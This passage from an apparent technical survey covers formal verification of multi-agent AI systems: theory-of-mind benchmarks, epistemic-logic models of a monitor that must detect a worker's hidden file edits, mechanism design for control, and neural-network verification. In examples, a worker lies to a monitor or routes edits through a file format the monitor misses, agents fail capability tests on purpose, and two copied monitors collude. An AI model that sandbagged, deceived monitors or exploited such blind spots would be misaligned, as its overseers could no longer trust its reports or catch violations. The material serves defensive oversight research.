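In the middle case, the first player has to ignore its own profession because the second player doesn't know it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly almost every time in the first two cases, but struggled in the last unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. Most of the other 13 models succeeded in only 20 to 30 percent of games of the middle case, often because they treated their private knowledge as shared. Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the word lists, which may have given it an advantage.

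Other researchers see a more lasting gap between answering questions about knowledge and acting on the answers. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but that small changes in format can upset the results and that models don't always act in line with their good predictions. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports a similar gap in 16 models that process both images and text.

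*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tasks to test whether agents can achieve a goal and whether they can answer questions about what other agents know. Several agents share a simulated house, but each can enter only some rooms and send only a few messages. A goal may require that a bowl is on the table and that another agent knows it is there. The task succeeds if the physical part of the goal is met, and agents are asked about the knowledge part at the end. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so failures should not come from trouble with moving around or handling objects.

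On the hard tasks, seven models answered 45 percent of the questions correctly on average, but none completed any task in all three attempts. Of 40 failures that Juneja and colleagues examined, 37 came from poor handling of who knew what. For example, one agent named the right cabinet only after its partners had put the object in the wrong one.

The zero overstates the models' weakness. The program that wrote the hard tasks took most of its examples from tasks that leading models had failed, which made low scores more likely. No model completed more than 9 percent of the hard tasks in a single attempt, so three successes in a row were very unlikely. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Flash showed the opposite gap, completing 42.5 percent in a single attempt but answering only 27.5 percent of the questions correctly.

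Another possibility is that models can draw the inference but don't always use it unprompted. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B recognized what people in a story knew or believed 99 percent of the time but predicted their behavior correctly only 29 percent of the time. A reminder to consider the person's state of mind raised this to 63 percent. The model is small and old, so these results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a prompt can close part of the gap.

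Training might close more of this gap. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) trains models to write a rule that connects what someone saw with what they believe and will do. *EpiAgent* (2026) adds a trained step in which an agent infers what others privately know before it acts.

Language models will probably keep getting better at answering questions about who knows what. The evidence on how well they act on what others know is weaker, because EnactToM tested older models than HopToM did and its hardest tasks were chosen for being hard. A designer doesn't need to know how well models do this in general, because a protocol usually depends on only a few inferences.

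### Testing the inferences in a protocol

Take the monitor's rule about reminders, and suppose the folder sends it a receipt whenever someone opens the result. A test could go as follows:

1. List the inferences that agents have to draw themselves. Here the monitor must judge K_m K_d clean. Leave out conditions that a guard evaluates.
2. Generate pairs of histories that differ in one detail and have different answers. In both histories, the monitor replaces "pending" with "clean" at step 5. In one, the releaser opens the result at step 6, so the monitor knows that the releaser knows. In the other, the releaser opens it only at step 4 and has seen only "pending", so the monitor should send a reminder.
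3. Compute the answers with a model checker or a DEL program, and make sure that shortcuts fail. A monitor that checks only whether the releaser opened the file will get the second history wrong.
4. Show the agent exactly what it would see in use, including the real message format, irrelevant messages and any compaction of its context. Most benchmarks tell the model the whole story, but a working agent sees only its own part of it.
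5. Test the action and the answer separately. In one copy of the run, let the monitor decide whether to send a reminder. In another, ask whether the releaser knows that the file is clean. Asking before the agent acts could work as a reminder and hide the failure.

Conditions about the past, such as a requirement that the releaser know what the monitor knew at step 3, need their own histories. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) found that six older models were much better at identifying a person's current belief than the belief that person held before a change of mind.

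The combination of answer and action suggests what to fix:

| Answer | Action | Likely problem | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The agent can draw the inference but doesn't use it | Add a reminder at that step, or let a guard decide |
| Wrong | Right | The agent has a habit that happens to work, such as always sending a reminder | Add histories in which the habit fails |
| Wrong | Wrong | The agent doesn't draw the inference | Allow more thinking, or have a program put the conclusion in the agent's context |

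The designer should run each history several times and measure both the average success rate and the share of histories on which every run succeeds. The designer also has to rerun the tests after any change to the model, the prompt, the thinking budget or the message format.

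## Assumptions that fail for trained systems, and what can still be proved

Tests like those in the last section measure how often an agent draws an inference. A proof covers every run of a formal model, but it applies to real agents only if they meet the model's assumptions. Computer scientists developed much of epistemic logic for processors that run known programs, and six of its usual assumptions are doubtful for agents trained on data.

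### Agents that miss consequences

Under logical omniscience, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. As an extreme example, suppose the worker sees a public RSA key, which contains the product of two large primes. A number has only one prime factorization, so the two primes are the same in every world the worker considers possible. The worker therefore "knows" the primes, and with them the private key, even if computing them would take impractically long.

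The error can only overstate what an agent knows. A real agent may fail to work out something it knows in this sense, but if K_i φ is false, better reasoning won't let it establish φ from the information it has. Impossibility results, such as the argument from two runs with the same log, therefore still hold.

Awareness logic, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern developed in the 1980s, gives each agent, at each world, a list of the formulas it is aware of. An agent explicitly knows φ if K_i φ is true and φ is on its list. Suppose the log shows that the worker restored a backup, and the monitor knows that every restore overwrites the forbidden file. Then K_m P e is true, but the monitor explicitly knows of the edit only if P e is on its list. The run-time verifier by He and colleagues uses such lists and adds new facts to them through an operation for expanding awareness. The weakness of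 awareness logic is that a list can contain anything, so the designer has to find out from tests, or guess, which conclusions the agent will reach.

In 1994, Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed algorithmic knowledge, in which each agent has an algorithm that takes a formula and the agent's local state and returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". The agent algorithmically knows φ if the algorithm returns "yes" for φ. The algorithm is sound if it returns "yes" only when K_i φ is true and "no" only when K_i φ is false.

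For a language-model agent, the algorithm is the language model together with its prompt and thinking budget, and in practice nobody can prove that this combination is sound. The best repair is to have a sound program answer the question, so that the agent only has to read the answer. The knowledge monitor that tracks a set of possible states is sound because it reports "edit" only if every state in the set includes an edit.

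Secrecy conditions need a different fix. Plain K is the cautious choice because it assumes the worker has unlimited reasoning, but that assumption makes public-key encryption useless. Security researchers often use a model that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983, in which an attacker can intercept and resend any message but can read an encrypted one only with the right key. In this model, a worker without the key observes that there is a message but not its contents.

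### No list of possible runs

The designer of an ordinary program can work out its possible runs from the code, but this isn't feasible for a trained policy. Although the policy's weights determine what it does in each context, nobody can go through all the contexts, and a language model that samples its output gives some probability to almost every reply. Recorded test runs leave out anything the agent could have done but didn't.

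In Bollig's terms, a white-box model matches the implementation, a gray-box model leaves some of it open, and a black-box system has no reliable model. A trained agent can be a black box even when the system around it has a gray-box model. The designer usually knows which tools the agent can call and what they do, and can write a model in which the agent may take any permitted action at any step.

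The model file for the release protocol already treats the worker this way, so the proof doesn't depend on what training has made the worker likely to do. But the monitor in that file always reports what it read. If the monitor is a language model, the designer should also include the possibility that it reports "clean" after reading a log that shows an edit. The releaser's condition K_d clean then fails, as it does with a faulty log, unless an ordinary program reads the log and sends the report instead.

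The number of agents may also be unknown. For systems built from many copies of one programmed agent, Kouvaros describes a remedy in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*. The remedy is to find a cutoff, a number of agents such that checking every system up to that size settles the question for all larger ones. His group at Imperial College London found a procedure that always yields a cutoff, including for conditions about knowledge, if all the agents move in step. In other settings a cutoff may not exist.

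### What carries over from a larger model

A model that allows every permitted action will contain runs that the real system never produces. To see which verdicts still hold for the real system, let R be the set of runs it can produce and M the set of runs in the model, where every run in R is also in M. Each agent has the same observations and memory in both. Let φ be a fact about the run, such as "there has been an edit", that doesn't depend on what other runs are possible.

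If K_m φ is true in M at some point of a real run, then it is also true in R at that point:

1. Since K_m φ is true in M, φ is true at every point of M that the monitor can't distinguish from this one.
2. Every point of R that the monitor can't distinguish from this one is also a point of M, so φ is true there.
3. By the definition of K, K_m φ is therefore true in R.

Diagnosability, the condition that the monitor comes to know of every edit, also carries over from M to R. Suppose M satisfies G(e → F K_m P e), and take a real run with an edit. This run is also in M, so K_m P e is true in M at the edit or some later step. By the argument above, it is true in R at the same step, so any deadline met in M is also met in R.

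In this example, the model allows the worker to edit the file in two ways, but the real worker never uses the second.

| Run | What happens at step 1 | Log at steps 1 and 2 | Possible in reality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No edit | ok, ok | Yes |
| 2 | The worker edits the file with a text editor | ok, warn | Yes |
| 3 | The worker edits the file with a shell command | ok, warn | No |

In the model, the monitor considers runs 2 and 3 possible after the log "ok, warn". Both runs contain an edit, so the monitor knows that an edit occurred. In reality only run 2 fits the log, and since run 2 contains an edit, the monitor still knows this.

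ALogical finding that an agent doesn't know something doesn't carry over, because it may depend on a run that can't happen. This matters if, for example, the worker must never learn that an audit has taken place.

| Run | What happens | What the worker sees | Possible in reality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No audit | A fast reply | Yes |
| 2 | An audit | A slow reply | Yes |
| 3 | No audit, but the network is busy | A slow reply | No |

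In the model, a worker that gets a slow reply can't rule out run 3, so the audit is opaque, meaning the worker never learns of it. But if the real network is never busy, a slow reply occurs only in run 2, so a worker that gets one knows there was an audit.

The proof extends to any formula that is evaluated over single runs and in which K never appears inside a negation or to the left of an implication. Step 2 applies to each K in turn, starting with the innermost. It also works for distributed and common knowledge, because removing runs can only shrink the set of points that must satisfy φ.

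| Condition | Does a positive verdict carry over from M to R? |
|---|---|
| The releaser knows that the file is clean whenever it ships | Yes |
| The monitor knows whether there has been an edit | Yes |
| The releaser knows that the monitor knows, or they have common knowledge | Yes |
| The monitor learns of every edit, with or without a deadline | Yes |
| An alarm is correct and complete | Yes, because neither formula contains K |
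| An alarm is on whenever the monitor knows of an edit | No |
| The worker never learns of an audit | No |
| Whenever the worker learns of a test, the monitor learns that it has | No |
| The releaser ships in at least one run | No |

If a check of a condition marked "yes" fails, the real system may still be safe. Bollig warns that a verdict about all runs of a gray-box model can mislead, because some of those runs may be impossible in reality. The designer should therefore check whether both runs in the counterexample can happen. An impossible run can be removed from the model, but only for a reason that doesn't depend on the agent's good behavior. For example, the designer can remove a run in which the worker uses the shell if the worker has no shell access, but not because the worker never used the shell in testing.

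To prove that an event stays secret from the worker, the designer needs a model that includes every run in which the event might occur. For each of these runs, the designer must also know of another that can really happen, looks the same to the worker, and doesn't include the event. In the audit example, the designer could make run 3 possible in reality by randomly delaying some replies when there is no audit.

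### Observations that the model gets wrong

An agent may get information through channels nobody has listed, such as the timing of another agent's replies. A language model's written reasoning may also omit what drives its decision.

As with memory, some of these errors are harmless. If the model gives the monitor fewer observations than it really has, the monitor also knows in reality everything it knows in the model. For secrecy, the model should instead give the worker every observation it might have.

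A worker that secretly receives information may also act on it. A model that lets the worker take any permitted action at any step already covers this, since it includes every sequence of actions the worker could choose. Written reasoning should be modeled as a message that may be false, like any other message from a language model, but the monitor can still use it as a reason to look more closely.

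### Agents that don't know the protocol

Anything true throughout a formal model is common knowledge among its agents, including the rule that the monitor reads the log before it reports. A real releaser has to get this information from its prompt, training or experience. If the monitor comes from another company, the releaser may not know whether it reads the log before reporting "clean".

Whether this matters depends on who evaluates the condition. If a guard does, then only the guard's designer has to know the protocol.

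If the releaser decides for itself, the model also needs runs for every protocol that the releaser can't rule out. Suppose version 1 of the monitor reads the log and version 2 doesn't. The real system uses version 1, but nobody has told the releaser. With both versions in the model, a clean report can come with an edited file, so K_d clean is false. Adding one sentence to the prompt to tell the releaser which version is running makes K_d clean true again.

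For secrecy, it is safer to assume that the worker knows the whole protocol. Cryptographers have had a similar rule since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

### Events without an exact definition

Every formula about a hidden event assumes that the event either happens or doesn't at each step. This works for "the worker edited the file", but "the worker deceived the monitor" first needs a definition of deception, and reasonable people will define it differently. The monitor never sees the hidden event, but as Bollig notes, the model has to represent it explicitly before anyone can define a correct diagnosis.

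The best repair is often to use two exact definitions, one narrow and one broad, and to leave the cases between them open. For example:

- A false report occurs when the worker reports "no edit" although it has edited the file.
- A lie occurs when the worker reports "no edit" and knows that it has edited the file.

Every lie is a false report, because an agent can know only what is true. The reverse doesn't hold. If context compaction has removed all trace of the edit from the worker's context, the worker may send a false report without lying. With A for the alarm, the designer can now require

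G(lie → F A) ∧ G(A → P false-report).

The alarm must come on after every lie and must stay off until there has been a false report. After an honest mistake, it may come on or stay off, so nobody has to decide whether carelessness counts as deception.

The definition of a lie contains K_w, which here stands to the left of an arrow, so this requirement can hold in a larger model and still fail in the real system. The worker may know more in reality than in the model, so more of its false reports may be lies. The designer can avoid the problem by requiring an alarm after every false report. Under either version, the alarm misses a worker that misleads the monitor with true statements, so this behavior belongs on the list of violations that the alarm can't detect.

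### Knowledge that is never quite certain

Suppose the monitor is a language model that misses 1 percent of edits and never reports one that didn't happen. A clean report then can't make K_d clean true, so a releaser that needs this knowledge will never ship. The usual fix is to replace K with a probability, as in common p-belief, and let the releaser ship if "clean" is probable enough.

The probability depends on how often the worker edits the file. If it does so in a fraction q of runs, then after a clean report the probability of an edit is

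0.01q / (0.01q + 1 − q).

This is about 0.1 percent for q = 10 percent and about 8 percent for q = 90 percent. A measured value of q may become useless if the worker changes its behavior after testing.

A different guarantee holds whatever the probability q that the worker edits the file. The chance that it does so and then gets a clean report is 0.01q, which is at most 1 percent. But this requires the monitor to catch 99 percent of whatever edits the worker chooses to make. If the monitor misses 1 percent of edits on average but half of those in some unusual file format, a worker that has found this out can get half of its edits through by using that format.

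The simple transfer argument also fails for probabilities, because adding runs to a model can only take knowledge away but can move a probability in either direction. An agent can also assign a high probability to something it does not know. In the secrecy example, suppose that audits occur in 10 percent of runs and always cause slow replies, and that the designer adds delays to 1 percent of the other runs. The worker then never knows that there was an audit, but after a slow reply it can be 92 percent sure. To bring this down to 50 percent, the designer would have to add delays to about 11 percent of the runs without an audit.

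### Agents with unknown aims and abilities

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies agents about which the designer knows very little. Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies which rules and rewards lead self-interested agents to a desired result. Each agent has a type, which specifies what it can do, what it wants and what it believes about the world. With several agents, the type also includes beliefs about the other agents' types, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. The agents need not have a common prior, so the framework drops the assumption that everyone knows the model and uses probabilities in place of certain knowledge.

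Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. An agent that passes a hacking test can therefore hack, while one that fails may have failed on purpose. In our terms, the designer can learn from such a test that an agent has an ability, but never that the agent lacks it.

In one of their results, a designer evaluates an agent and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable agents have aims closer to the designer's, evaluation works as well as if the designer knew the agent's type from the start. If more capable agents have aims further from the designer's, evaluation is useless and the best rule gives every agent the same permissions, because capable agents would have a reason to hide what they can do if showing it led to stricter permissions. The result assumes that ability and aims vary together along a single scale.

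With several agents, the designer can use what each believes about the others. Here is the paper's example, retold with two monitors. The worker edits the file half the time. If it doesn't, neither monitor finds a trace. If it does, exactly one monitor finds a trace, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. Both monitors should approve a clean file and reject an edited one, but each would rather approve every time. The designer can't see the file and has to rely on their reports.

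A monitor that finds a trace is certain that the other found nothing. A monitor that finds nothing gives probability 2/3 to the other having found nothing too. The designer can exploit this difference by scoring each monitor's report against the other's:

| A monitor's report | Score if the other reports "nothing" | Score if the other reports "trace" |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Trace" | 1 | −1 |

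The scores come from a standard rule for rewarding accurate forecasts. Each report goes with a belief about the other monitor's report. The score is twice the probability that this belief gave to the other monitor's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of all the belief's probabilities. For "nothing" followed by "nothing", the score is 2 × 2/3 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 7/9.

If the other monitor is honest, a monitor that found nothing expects 5/9 from saying so and 1/3 from claiming a trace, while a monitor that found a trace gets 1 from reporting it and 7/9 from hiding it. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The designer also pays each monitor an amount that cancels its preference for approving, and attaches an infinite penalty to any action other than the one the two reports call for. Honest reports and correct decisions are then an equilibrium, meaning that neither monitor gains by changing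 its behavior alone.

Bergemann and colleagues prove a general version. The designer can get at least two agents to carry out any plan that is within their abilities, provided that

- each agent has finitely many possible types, and the designer knows what each type believes;
- no two types of the same agent have the same beliefs about the other agents;
- rewards cost nothing and can be as large as necessary.

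These are strong conditions, and the paper presents the result as a benchmark. The proof also doesn't rule out other equilibria. If one monitor always reports "trace" and the other always reports "nothing", neither gains by changing its report alone, and the designer rejects every file. If both always report "nothing", each gets 7/9, more than the average of 2/3 they get when both are honest, and every edited file passes. This isn't an equilibrium, since either monitor could get 1 by switching to "trace". But the proof assumes that the monitors choose independently, and two copies of the same language model may make the same choice for the same reasons.

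The idea has some experimental support. Bergemann and colleagues describe work by Qiu and others in which scoring language models against each other's answers recovered most of the accuracy lost to training in deception. The designer didn't need to know each model's beliefs, because another language model estimated how likely one answer was given another.

In another example, a weak monitor chooses the rewards for a stronger agent. The monitor can't do the task itself and may have aims of its own. Bergemann and colleagues construct a set of reward schedules for the monitor to choose from. Whatever its bias, the monitor will pick one that makes the stronger agent do what the human wants. However, they assume that the monitor can see exactly how the stronger agent's aims differ from the human's, and finding this out may be most of the difficulty for a real monitor.

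### Proofs about small neural agents

If a proof covers every action an agent is permitted to take, it holds whichever network controls the agent, but some guarantees can't be proved this way. For example, a robot with working motors can always crash, so proving that it won't requires examining the network that controls it.

For agents with ordinary programs, the Imperial College group can check conditions about knowledge. For agents with neural networks, Kouvaros describes methods for checking conditions about time and about what agents can bring about, within a limited number of steps. Without that limit, even whether such a system can ever reach a given state is undecidable. Checking a single network is easier, and in four years the group's tool went from handling networks of a few thousand nodes to handling millions, including vision systems for aircraft made by Boeing. But each such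 check covers one decision by one network, for a limited set of inputs.

The closest link to epistemic logic is the neural interpreted system. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, implements each agent's observation function in an interpreted system as a neural network. The agent then chooses its action using ordinary rules. Its local state consists of its private variables and the network's latest output, so the definition of K would apply unchanged. But the formulas the paper checks are about strategy and contain no K.

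The test case has two aircraft on course for a near collision. Every second, each pilot's neural advisory system recommends climbing, descending or holding, and the pilot picks an acceleration that fits the advice. Each system has nine networks, each with seven hidden layers of 45 nodes. The main question was whether one pilot can ensure that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in altitude after a given number of seconds, whatever the other pilot does.

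The tool answers this by turning the networks and the aircraft's motion into linear inequalities. Each node outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so describing it takes only one yes-or-no variable. A standard optimization program then searches for values that satisfy all the inequalities. For two of the four starting positions, Akintunde and colleagues got answers for up to five seconds of flight in under ten seconds of computation. For the other two, three seconds of flight took one to five minutes for one and over 16 minutes for the other, and no version of the method finished four seconds of flight within an hour.

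### Neural agents with memory

The agents in the aircraft example use a network only to perceive. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) covers agents whose decisions come from recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next. The method handles several agents at once and all formulas of linear temporal logic, including those without a time limit.

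The method first makes a quick estimate. It computes the lowest and highest value each node could have, and passes these bounds on to the next layer and the next step. In a small example from the paper, the bounds put the output at no more than 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, although the true output is always 0. They are too wide because the calculation ignores that two nodes depend on the same inputs and can't both take their extreme values. As with a larger set of runs, such bounds can prove that a value stays below a limit, but not that it exceeds one. If the estimate isn't enough, the method uses exact inequalities, simplified with the bounds.

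To prove that a condition always holds, the program looks for a set of states that contains all the starting states and that the system can never leave. If the condition is true throughout this set, it always holds. To refute "the agent eventually reaches its goal", the program looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal, since the system could then repeat that loop forever. Neither search always succeeds, and Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can settle every case.

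They set a time limit of 10,000 seconds for each check.

| Environment | Recurrent layers in each network | Question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | One of 16 nodes, one of 32, or two of 16 | Does the pole always stay near vertical? | 5 to 12 seconds for two layers of 16; two of four checks for 32 nodes ran out of time |
| Swinging up a pendulum | One of 10 nodes, one of 20, or two of 10 | Does it eventually reach the top? | Three of four checks for two layers of 10 ran out of time |
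| Landing a spacecraft | Two of 32 nodes | Is the craft's tilt within limits after 1 to 10 steps? | Up to 553 seconds |
| Two or four agents moving to landmarks | Two of 8 nodes | Does the first agent reach a landmark and stay there? | Almost exponential in the number of steps, up to nine |

On the pole-balancing task, the network with two layers of 16 nodes was proved to keep the pole balanced forever, while the network with a single layer of 16 failed every version of the test. On the landing task, the earlier method from *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) needed more than two hours for five steps and ran out of time at six. The new method took about a minute for five steps.

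The formulas in these experiments describe only the environment, so they can't express what an agent knows. This matters less for conditions that must hold whenever an agent takes a particular action. Suppose the method proved that a neural releaser never ships an edited file. The releaser's action depends only on its current input and hidden state, so Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle applies. Whenever the releaser ships a file, it knows that the file has not been edited, in the sense that its input and hidden state rule out an edit.

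The same method could probably check a monitor's deadline by searching for two runs with the same log. The designer could write the inequalities for two copies of the system, require the monitor's observations to match until the deadline, and let only one copy contain an edit. This would double the number of variables, so with current methods it would work only for very small networks and a few steps.

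### Why transformers are harder

Language models are transformers, networks that process text using attention, an operation that lets each position draw information from other positions. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified version in which each attention operation copies from exactly one position, the one with the highest score. The paper considers one of the simplest questions about a network, whether there is at least one input that it accepts. For a releaser, the question might be whether there is at least one context in which it ships without a report.

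They prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. Solving it can require exponential memory, and under standard assumptions no algorithm solves every case in less than doubly exponential time. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same inputs is equally hard.

The proof shows that a small transformer can check a very long pattern. Suppose the input is a list of entries separated by #, each with a four-digit binary counter and a symbol. At each #, attention finds the previous # and compares the counters, so the transformer can check that they run from 0000 to 1111 without a gap. With n-digit counters, the list has 2ⁿ entries, but the transformer grows only moderately.

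Many such lists can follow one another as the rows of a table. At each entry, attention can find the latest earlier entry with the same counter value, which is the one directly above it. The transformer can therefore check that each row follows correctly from the row before, and so check the complete record of a computation, such as one that counts through all binary numbers with 2ⁿ digits. That record has at least 2^(2ⁿ) rows, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10, and the transformer can be built to reject any shorter input.

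The same construction limits model checking. A checker like MCMAS needs each agent described as a set of states with rules for moving between them. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that for some transformers, the smallest equivalent machine of this kind is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. Recurrent networks can need exponentially more space than an equivalent transformer, so translating the transformer into a recurrent network and applying methods for recurrent agents doesn't avoid the problem.

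Other versions of the problem are hard too. In 2026, Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that verifying transformers is undecidable for the attention that language models normally use, if the precision has no fixed limit. They report that Sälzer and others had already shown that verification with fixed numerical precision can take exponential time, even for an algorithm that is allowed to guess.

These results concern the worst case over all networks and over inputs of any length. A real language model has a maximum input length, so its possible inputs are finite, but there are still far too many to check one by one. The model may also never have learned to maintain such a counter. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of this research, calls relating such results to trained models a central challenge. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers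 that can't encode large counters and may be easier to verify. They write that transformers remain largely out of reach of the tools that work for simpler networks.

He and colleagues cite the hardness result as a reason to check a language model's output instead of its network. A proof based on the larger model similarly avoids the problem. If the worker has no write access after the monitor opens the log, the releaser's knowledge that the file is clean doesn't depend on what the worker's network computes. The designer then has to verify the access control, the log and the program that reads it, all of which are ordinary software.
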